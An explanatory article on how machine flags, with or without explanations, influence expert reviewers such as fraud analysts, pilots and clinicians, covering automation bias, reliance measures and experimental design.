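# How machine flags change expert judgement, with and without explanations

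## Machine flags and the experts who review them

A machine flag is a mark that a computer program puts on a case so that a person will look at it. Shops and banks flag card payments that may be fraudulent. Hospitals use software to flag scans that may show disease, and researchers in Copenhagen used a program to monitor emergency calls and alert the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. An expert reviewer then decides whether the flag is right. Psychologists have studied how automated advice changes such decisions since at least the 1990s. Machine learning has raised the further question of whether it helps to give the reviewer an explanation along with the flag.

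Suppose an online shop receives an order for a $900 camera. The delivery address is new to the customer's account, the order came in at 3 a.m., and the buyer's IP address is in another country. The shop's fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the payment goes to an analyst, who must block it or let it through. The buyer could be either a thief with a stolen card number or a customer on holiday buying a present for his sister.

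### How a payment becomes a flag

The fraud model is a classifier, a program that uses patterns in past cases with known outcomes to assign new cases to classes, here fraudulent and genuine. One common type, the random forest, consists of many decision trees. Each tree runs the payment through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount exceeds $500 and whether the address is new, until the payment ends up in a group of past payments with the same answers. The tree's estimate is the share of frauds in that group, and the forest's score is the average of its trees' estimates. The shop sets a threshold, say 0.70, and flags every payment that scores above it for a person to review.

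Any threshold produces false flags, which are genuine payments scored above it, and missed cases, which are frauds scored below it. Because fraud is rare, catching a few more frauds means flagging many more genuine payments. The retailer's dataset in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020) held about 9.3 million payments, of which 2% were fraudulent. The table below applies that rate to 10,000 payments, which gives 200 frauds. The other figures are invented to show the trade-off.

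| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Genuine payments flagged | Share of flags that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 20 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.70 | 140 | 60 | 294 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 120 | 49 | 62% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 spares 245 genuine customers a flag but lets another 60 frauds through. The shop would need a better classifier to reduce both kinds of error at once.

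A score of 0.80 need not mean an 80% chance of fraud. In the same figures, only 60 of the 305 payments scored between 0.70 and 0.90 are frauds, about one in five, so the camera order is probably genuine. Scores in real systems can also differ from the chance of fraud. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online merchant whose model scored payments from 0 to 1000, as described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Payments scored between 500 and 617 went to analysts, and about 15% of the payments under review were fraudulent.

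Should the analyst block a payment that has a one-in-five chance of being fraud? That depends on what each mistake costs, and Amarasinghe and colleagues put the merchant's costs into symbols. Per dollar of the payment, a missed fraud costs α, which covers the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge and the risk of attracting more fraud. A wrongly blocked payment costs β + δλ, where β is the probability of losing the sale, δ the probability of losing the customer, and λ the customer's future worth as a multiple of this payment. If *p* is the chance of fraud, it follows that blocking is the cheaper choice when

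*p*α > (1 − *p*)(β + δλ).

When the probability of fraud is *p* = 0.2, the analyst should block the payment if a missed fraud costs more than four times as much as a wrongly blocked payment. So she can be right to block a payment that is probably genuine. Plain accuracy doesn't account for this, because it measures only whether an answer matches the truth about the case.

### Why a person comes after the flag

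The merchant automatically approved payments that its model scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts mainly reviewed the payments in between. Each shop chooses its own cut-offs, but with these, nobody would have looked at the camera order. Jesus and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with the same merchant, and in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) they similarly describe the analysts as deciding the payments about which the model is more uncertain.

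Part of the analyst's job is to provide a second check on the model. This works to the extent that she and the model make mistakes on different payments. If the same thief fools both, her review doesn't catch the fraud.

She is also supposed to know things that the model doesn't. She sees details such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction, but Jesus and colleagues point out that these are the model's own input data, so anything she adds has to come from her experience of how people shop or from some other source. The merchant's analysts had a third option, which was to escalate a payment to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer and ask whether he was trying to buy the item. A phone call would probably settle the camera order, but it takes far more time than a click, so the shop can't phone everyone.

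In medicine, the gap between the model's information and the expert's can be wider. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults. The tool uses questionnaires and interview scores but no information about posture, facial expression or way of life, which a psychiatrist picks up by talking to the patient.

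### Leaning on the flag too much or too little

A flag can influence the analyst without causing a mistake, as when she blocks the camera order because of the flag and the order is a fraud. Over-reliance is accepting the machine's output when it is wrong and the reviewer could have judged correctly. For example, the analyst blocks a genuine order because of the 0.80, though she could have seen from the customer's history that it was genuine. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as when the order is a fraud but the analyst approves it because she has seen false flags all week.

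Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the distinction between the two failures to Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse in 1997. Both words describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the machine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers and argue for keeping reliance separate from trust, partly because people may have to use a system they distrust.

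Researchers differ on how strictly to define over-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) counts any acceptance of an incorrect AI prediction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the user first answered correctly alone and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. The stricter definition is better in that it excludes an analyst who would have blocked the camera order anyway, since the flag didn't cause her mistake. But it requires an answer given before the flag appears, and an analyst who opens a payment with the score already showing never gives one. A compromise is to require only that she *could* have judged correctly.

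Under-reliance gets less attention, but the Copenhagen emergency calls show that it can matter. On recorded calls, the program detected a larger share of cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so sooner. In a later randomised trial, though, dispatchers who received live alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who did not. Hildt suspects that the lack of explanation played a part, but also mentions poor training and the tool's many false alerts. Nobody studied the dispatchers' reasons, so the case is weak evidence that an explanation would have fixed the problem.

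Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this definition, an analyst who reads and weighs the whole file but lets the score sway her towards the wrong judgement has over-relied on the machine without showing automation bias, because she didn't use the score as a substitute for examining the file.

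Two kinds of error follow from it. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. The analyst blocks the camera order without opening the customer's history, which would have shown that he orders from that country every summer. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose this time that a thief does have the card, and tested it the day before with a $15 order. That order scored 0.30. The analyst has the account open and scrolls past it, though she would have recognised a test purchase at once if she had been reading every line herself. (A fraud that the shop approves automatically, with no person looking, is a missed case for the classifier. There was no reviewer to commit an omission error.)

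Experiments have found both errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) found that correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. Effort seems to be part of the cause. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

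### What counts as an explanation

A flag with no reason attached is a bare flag. Designers who want to add reasons mostly choose among four forms:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the score, for instance +0.25 for the new address. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fraudulent business deposits, uses numbers of this kind (Shapley values, a method from game theory), positive where a feature raises the risk and negative where it lowers it.
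- A heat map colours the parts of an image by their importance to the model's output, and a box frames the suspicious region. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, treat the heat map over a radiological image as the prototype of an explanation in clinical AI.
- An explanation by similar cases sets past cases that resemble the present one beside it, with their outcomes. The analyst might see five earlier camera orders to new addresses, four of which turned out to be frauds.
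- A written rationale argues for the output in sentences, and these days a language model usually writes it. The *ChequeMark* system has a language model turn the attribution numbers into plain-language reasons for the fraud officer.

What an explanation is about matters more than its form. Some explanations describe the model's computation, such as that the new address added 0.25 to the score, which is true even if the customer is buying a present for his sister. Others give reasons to believe the output is true. A note that the cardholder reported the card stolen that afternoon is a good reason, even if the model never had the report. The word "explainability" covers both kinds. Hildt quotes one definition that requires a person to be able to reconstruct why the system made its prediction, and another that requires the system to "adequately justify" it.

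An explanation of a model's score can easily be mistaken for evidence about the case. If a language model writes "This payment is suspicious because the address is new" from the attribution numbers, the sentence only describes how the flagging model calculated its score, even though it sounds like an argument about the payment. *ChequeMark* describes a system that recalculates a client's risk after removing one transaction partner from the data, and calls the result a causal explanation. The result shows how the partner affects the score, but not whether the partner belongs to a fraud ring.

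Doctors can misread heat maps in the same way. Hildt discusses a study in which researchers trained several neural networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%, and applied LIME, which approximates a complex model near one prediction with a simpler one. The highlighted brain regions overlapped only partly between networks. Nobody knows whether the networks or LIME produced the differences, but either way a doctor can't read such a map as a picture of where the disease is.

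### Do reasons help the reviewer?

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

Supporters of explanations argue that a clinician who is given one can find and override the machine's errors, and can settle a disagreement with the machine whichever of them is wrong. They often cite a model that learned to treat asthma as protection against severe pneumonia because hospitals had given asthmatic patients aggressive intensive care. A doctor who sees "asthma: lowers risk" has grounds to distrust the output. For payments, *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) calls for enough detail for an analyst to decide whether the transaction was flagged correctly. Hildt adds that the user of an unexplained tool can decide only whether to rely on it.

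Others think that reasons mainly make the machine more persuasive. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) concludes from earlier experiments that people appear more likely to accept a recommendation that comes with an explanation, whether or not the model is correct, so the explanation helps when the machine is right and hurts when it is wrong. On this view, the analyst sees three plausible reasons next to the 0.80 and stops looking. The results of a small study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), don't fit this view. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but accepted the machine's advice about as often as without them. The paper interprets the explanation as a "reassurance cue" that participants didn't weigh as evidence.

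*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the effect depends on how easily the reviewer can check the answer. In its example, a person told by a machine that a maze has a way through must solve the maze to check, but if the machine also draws the path, she can check it in seconds. By that standard, +0.25 for a new address is of little use to the analyst, because it doesn't help her work out who placed the order. A link to the cardholder's report of a stolen card would help a lot. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to check.

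The last group considers tested reliability more important than reasons. Its best-known member, the philosopher Alex John London, points out that medicine has always used treatments that nobody fully understands, and that rigorous testing is often a better guide than a theory of why something works. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) argues similarly that once a model has proven its performance, the drawbacks of explaining it may outweigh the benefits. For the camera order, that would mean telling the analyst that one in five payments at this score is fraudulent, without giving the reasons for the flag.

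Critics reply that test results often don't hold in other settings. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training, but in a poorly lit Thai hospital many of the images were too poor to grade. A tested rate is also the same for every payment at that score, so it can't help the analyst pick out the one in five. Blackman and Veerapen, who lean towards London's side, doubt that explanations solve this either, citing recent findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

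## What an independent reviewer adds, and how influence is measured

Suppose a shop's classifier flags 1,000 payments, 300 of them wrongly. An analyst who judges every flagged payment for herself rejects 80% of the false flags, so 60 genuine payments are still blocked. During the holiday season, she accepts half of all flags without examining them, including 150 of the false ones. She examines the other 150 false flags and wrongly accepts 20% of them, or 30, so 180 genuine payments are now blocked. She is as accurate as before on the payments she examines, but she now examines only half of those flagged.

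The shortcut also stops more fraud. Suppose she wrongly rejects 10% of the 700 correct flags when she examines them all, which lets 70 frauds through. If she accepts half of the flags unexamined, only 35 get through. Overall, the shortcut blocks 120 more genuine customers and stops 35 more frauds. If the payments are of similar size, it saves money whenever a missed fraud costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment. Judging whether a flag's influence does harm requires counting its effects on right and wrong flags separately.

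### How often both checks fail

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the general rule for breast screening, where a reader examines X-ray films for signs of cancer and a program marks features that deserve a look. If program and reader fail independently, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates. Otherwise the rule needs another term:

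P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the program's and the reader's chances of missing a cancer rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive when cancers that are hard for the program to detect are also hard for the reader. In the invented figures below, the reader never sees the program's marks.

| Cancers | Share of all | Program misses | Reader misses | Both miss |
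|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 50% | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |

If the program and the reader missed cancers independently, both would miss 10% × 20% = 2% of them. They both miss 3.2%, so the covariance is 1.2 percentage points, or 32 missed cancers per 1,000 instead of 20. If the reader instead missed 35% of the cancers that are easy for the program and 5% of the hard ones, the covariance would be negative and both would miss only 8. This is why Strigini and colleagues think a program that is especially good at the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it were much worse at most others.

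The same equation works for false flags. The classifier and an analyst who never sees its score can both wrongly label a present sent to a sister abroad as fraud. Hiding the score prevents it from influencing the analyst, but her errors can still be correlated with the classifier's.

Shared errors of this kind seem to be common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. In cases where one person's answer differed from the AI's, the study looked at how a second person had answered. Neither person had seen the AI's answer. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person gave the correct answer only 47% of the time.

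### When the reader sees the program's marks

The calculation above assumes that the reader's own search for features is unaffected by the program. Strigini and colleagues doubted this. The intended procedure was to read the films first and look at the marks afterwards, but nothing necessarily stopped a busy reader from looking at both together. So they wrote a second model that allows for any amount of influence:

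P(reader misses) = P(reader misses when program finds) + P(program misses) × *t*

Here *t* is the reader's miss rate when the program misses the cancer, minus her miss rate when the program finds it. This equation applies to one class of similar cases at a time. The overall miss rate is the average over the classes, weighted by how common each class is.

In their illustrative figures, the reader misses 14% of easy cancers when the program finds them and 18% when it doesn't, so *t* is 0.04. For difficult cancers the rates are 40% and 90%, so *t* is 0.50. Suppose nine in ten cancers are easy, and engineers cut the program's miss rate on these to a tenth of what it was. The reader's overall miss rate falls only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers instead would lower it to 17.1%. Unless the reader changes too, no improvement to the program can lower her miss rate below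 what it is when the program finds the cancer.

A positive *t* does not prove that the program influenced the reader, because both may find the same cases difficult. In the table above, a reader who never saw the program's marks misses 32% of the cancers that the program misses and about 19% of those it finds, which gives a *t* of 0.13. Strigini and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest calling *t* a "coherence index". To measure influence, a researcher needs to know what the reader would have decided without the program.

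### Which answers changed

The most direct way to measure the influence of advice is to ask the reviewer for an answer before seeing it and another after. Suppose an analyst judges 200 payments this way, with advice from a model that labels each one as fraud or genuine. The model is right on 150 and wrong on 50.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 |
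| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 26 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

A common measure is agreement with wrong advice:

agreement with wrong advice = final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice

Here that is 26 ÷ 50, or 52%. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, measured over-reliance this way, without taking a first answer. For the analyst, this measure would be badly misleading, because she made 20 of the 26 errors before she saw any advice. Without first answers, the researcher could still estimate the model's effect by giving the same payments to a control group that gets no advice. If that group got 40% of them wrong, as the analyst did before seeing advice, the advice would account for the other 12 percentage points.

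The six cases in which she gave up a right answer for a wrong one are negative consultations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted these among pathologists as a measure of automation bias. The 14 cases in which she gave up a wrong answer for a right one are positive consultations. Subtracting the negative consultations from the positive ones gives the net effect of the advice, which is eight more right answers and raises her accuracy from 70% to 74%.

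Rates of negative consultation are hard to compare between studies because the denominators differ. Her six cases are 3% of all 200 payments, 9% of the 70 on which she and the model first disagreed, and 20% of the 30 on which she could have made this mistake. The count also doesn't show whether she stopped examining the file once she saw the label, so some of the six may not be automation bias.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

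relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

The analyst's relative AI reliance is 14 ÷ 40 = 0.35, and her relative self-reliance is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80. Both measures exclude the 130 payments on which she and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whom she relied on in those cases.

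Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance mean little on their own, because someone who always follows the machine scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made the example-based explanations look like a success. A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without).

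The two ratios also leave out how often each situation occurs. In Berger and colleagues' data, people switched to right advice in only 34% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, and kept their right answer against wrong advice in 80%. But the AI was right in most disagreements, so on those averages, 100 cases would produce about seven corrected answers and two or three right answers changed to wrong ones.

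Low relative self-reliance isn't always a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a machine is more accurate than a person and its errors follow no pattern she can detect, she does best by always following it, which makes her relative self-reliance zero.

### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

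Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, a program says 80%, and she settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.5, so she has moved half of the way. (The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis has the fraction upside down, which would give 2.)

Whether the move helped depends on the true figure. If it is 75%, her error has shrunk from 45 points to 20, but if it is 35%, her error has grown from 5 points to 20. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, so a higher average weight is harmful only where the advice is worse than the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is generally a rational response to well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way, which means most people underuse advice by that benchmark.

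The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when they are close. A pathologist who goes from 79 to 82 after the program estimates 80 gets a weight of 3. The weight is negative when the final estimate moves away from the advice. Many researchers replace negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can distort the average. An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because everyone may have moved halfway to the advice, or half may have adopted it completely while the other half ignored it.

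### Telling right advice from wrong

A reviewer might accept a lot of advice because she can tell when it is good or because she accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise, separates these two possibilities. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, *d′*, as the distance between the averages of the signal and the noise, measured in standard deviations. If sensitivity is zero, the reviewer can't tell signal from noise. The decision criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she answers "signal".

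Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. The hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice she follows. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0. A positive criterion *c* means that she tends to reject advice, and a negative one that she tends to accept it.

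For cases of disagreement, *H* is the same as relative AI reliance, and *F* is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The analyst with the 200 payments has *H* = 0.35 and *F* = 0.20, which gives *d′* = 0.46 and *c* = 0.61. She is poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either. A colleague who follows 80% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice has the same *d′*, but her *c* is −0.61. On these payments, the colleague would correct 32 answers and change about 20 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 12, against the analyst's 8. The colleague is no better at judging the advice and makes many more errors by following it, but she ends up more accurate because the advice is usually right.

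Berger and colleagues found this pattern in the fake-review data. The program was right 87% of the time, while participants working alone were right 51% of the time. Accepting more of the program's advice would have improved the participants' results.

Estimating these figures reliably takes many cases. If someone never follows wrong advice, *F* is zero and *d′* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. But when there are only a few wrong outputs, such a correction can largely determine the result.

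The theory also applies to the payment itself, with fraud as the signal. Here a flag *should* change the analyst's criterion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with an alert system does best by using two criteria, a lenient one after an alert and a strict one when there is none. In the earlier figures for 10,000 payments with a threshold of 0.70, the flagged payments included about 2 genuine ones for every fraud, and the rest included about 158. If blocking a genuine payment is as bad as letting a fraud through, the analyst's own evidence has to favour fraud by more than 2 to 1 before she blocks a flagged payment, and by more than 158 to 1 before she blocks an unflagged one.

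This works only if her evidence is separate from the classifier's. If the new address both raised the score and made her suspicious, she counts it twice. So a changed criterion alone doesn't show whether she used the flag well.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking reviewers how much they trust a system can't replace recording what they do, because people can rely on a system they distrust. Asking is easier than using any of the measures above, though, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected ratings of some kind.

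In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people followed the right advice.

Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. An analyst may become more confident in her answer just because the model's output matched it, even when both are wrong.

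### Answering twice, or comparing groups

Most researchers in this field take the before-and-after approach. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. In four, participants saw the advice from the start, and some of these experiments also included the two-step version. Having both answers lets a researcher identify each positive and negative consultation, and because each person is compared with herself, differences in skill between people matter less.

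An analyst who writes down an answer before seeing the score has already examined the file. The experiment therefore can't detect the most worrying effect of a flag, which is that an analyst who sees the score first might not examine the file at all. The analyst who answers first may also defend her answer because she has committed to it, which would make advice look less influential than it is in ordinary work. Being asked "do you want to change your answer?" might instead prompt some people to change it, which would make advice look more influential. Answering first is also a proposed safeguard against over-reliance, so an experiment that requires it may already be reducing the problem it is supposed to measure.

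People also change their answers without any advice. If the analyst would have switched three of her right answers to wrong ones on a second look anyway, the model caused only about half of her six negative consultations. A control group that answers twice without advice can measure how often such changes happen. This control matters more when the gap between answers is long. Rosbach and colleagues had their pathologists wait two weeks, which makes the first estimate harder to remember but leaves more time for judgement to drift.

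Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a larger set of readings, in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. They used regression to estimate how the support changed each reader's chance of a correct decision, because an average over all readers and films can hide cases where the support made a correct decision less likely.

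The other main design randomly assigns people to see the advice or not. Nobody has to answer before seeing the advice, so the group that gets it can work much as reviewers do on the job. In the example at the start, one group would wrongly accept 60 of the 300 false flags and the other 180, and the difference of 120 would be the effect of the flags. But this design shows only the net effect. If wrong advice misled some people and made others more careful, the two effects would partly cancel out, and researchers couldn't tell which answers had changed. The design also needs more participants, because chance differences in skill between the groups make the result less precise.

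In both designs, the experiments also rarely resemble the job. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. Strigini and colleagues mention a mammography trial that, to keep it reasonably short, included a far higher proportion of cancers than the under 1% found in screening. Readers who expect to find cancer may read mammograms differently.

The length of an experiment may matter too. Zhang and colleagues had participants guess the occupations of people from 50 short biographies. Above each biography was a model's prediction, and one in every block of five was wrong. As the series went on, participants generally spent less time on each biography and agreed more often with wrong predictions. The researchers suspected fatigue, so they had some participants do the task in ten short sessions, with links sent by WhatsApp. This made no clear difference,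 but there were only 47 participants, and some complained about the number of sessions. Participants may have grown tired or come to trust the model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers can also randomise whether people give a first answer, to test directly whether doing so changes their reliance on the program. Berger and colleagues describe such an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which lay participants predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw the program's prediction at the start, while others answered first and could then revise. If the two groups respond differently to the same predictions, answering first has changed reliance. To decide which group uses the program better, researchers still need to score responses to its right and wrong predictions separately.

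## How strongly experts follow automated advice

The first experiments on automation bias came from aviation. By the 1990s, cockpit computers did much of the monitoring of an aircraft. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with several colleagues, studied what people did when the computer was wrong and the other instruments were right. In these experiments, the flags were alerts and instructions that came without explanations.

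### False and missing alerts in the cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one of the best-known experiments in 1999. Students flew a simple flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and told them what to do. The researchers explained that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always accurate, so anyone could catch the aid's mistakes by looking at them.

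On a few occasions, a gauge showed a problem and the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. On a few other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. The first result is easier to interpret because the group without the aid shows how many events people miss anyway.

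Professional pilots also made these errors. Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a more realistic simulator and staged several automation failures for them to notice. The pilots missed 55% of them, according to Goddard's *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), a doctoral thesis that reviews this literature. They also received a false message that an engine was on fire, with no other sign of a fire. In questionnaires, pilots said that such a message wouldn't be enough on its own to justify shutting an engine down. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. (Goddard gives the commission rate in this study as 0%, which doesn't fit Mosier's account of the engine fire.)

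Shutting down the engine was a commission error but not obviously bad judgement, because an engine fire can destroy an aircraft and an airliner can fly with one engine off. The false memories are more worrying because a pilot who remembers evidence that wasn't there has no reason to think he relied on the message alone.

Mosier's team also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway made fewer errors, though this may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Goddard cites two other studies in which imposed accountability made people more vigilant. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

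Goddard describes a study by Sarter in which imperfect automation misled pilots less when it displayed the state of the system than when it gave them commands. A pilot who receives a command no longer has to work out what the problem calls for. Similarly, a fraud analyst has less to think about when a flag reads "block this payment" than when it reads "this address is new".

### Automation and attention

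In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed that attention is central to explaining why a pilot would not look at a gauge in front of him. They connected automation bias with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

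On their account, people move their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling well. A pilot may stop checking the gauge, or check it without thinking much about the reading. He can then miss a problem that the aid doesn't flag, or follow an instruction that the gauge contradicts. This can happen if he treats checking the machine as less urgent than his other work, even if he doesn't believe it is infallible.

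People may therefore monitor a good machine less well than a mediocre one. Goddard cites several studies in which complacency increased when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable, and others in which people became more vigilant when its reliability varied over time. Even so, fewer events may go unnoticed with the better machine. Suppose one aid misses 1% of events and its user catches half of those misses, so that 0.5% of all events go unnoticed. If another aid misses 10% and its user catches 80% of those misses, 2% of all events go unnoticed.

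Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. But in the flight simulation in *Check the box!*, people did better than a control group after the researchers explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. The findings are compatible if a warning reduces the errors without eliminating them. According to Goddard's summary, training reduces complacency more clearly than it reduces automation bias.

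### Pooled results from medicine

For *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) retrieved 13,821 papers from medicine, aviation and other fields, and 74 met their criteria. Four medical experiments were similar enough to combine. In three of them, by Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009), doctors read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, by Sowan (2006), nurses checked computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's infusions. The table uses the counts in Goddard's thesis.

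| Experiment | Errors with wrong computer output | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Across the pooled experiments, wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. The pooled risk ratio, which is the error rate with wrong output divided by the rate without it, was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). More precise experiments had more weight in this estimate.

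People who quote the 26% sometimes leave out the control groups' error rate. The cases were hard, and participants got 42% of them wrong without any computer output. With misleading output, they got 54% wrong, so the computer accounts for about 12 percentage points, or a little over a fifth of the errors.

The estimate is also probably less certain than its interval suggests, because 30 doctors supplied all 360 of Tsai's readings, and readings by the same doctor aren't independent. Sowan's nurses were checking an order, which isn't advice in the usual sense. Still, all four experiments found effects in the same direction, and the errors could affect treatment. In Southern's experiment, 17 of 56 doctors who saw the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who didn't see it.

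Other studies counted negative consultations, in which someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one. In four of these studies, Goddard found that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. After consulting a diagnostic program, doctors in Friedman's study gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In Westbrook's study, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% with a computer system, although they changed right answers to wrong ones in 7% of cases. None of the four studies controlled for people changing their minds on their own, so the computer may not have caused every change.

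Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 papers, only six of them from health care, to find out when automation bias appears. They rated how hard it was to verify the computer's output in each task. They found the bias in people doing just one task, typically a diagnosis in which the output was hard to verify, although researchers in aviation had mostly believed that it required multitasking. A pilot can check a gauge in a second and might skip it because he is busy, but a doctor checking a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram more or less has to read the electrocardiogram herself.

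Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental load is the common cause. They also warn that studies reported the bias in very different ways and that few tested it statistically against a control condition. Their explanation is therefore plausible but still needs direct tests.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

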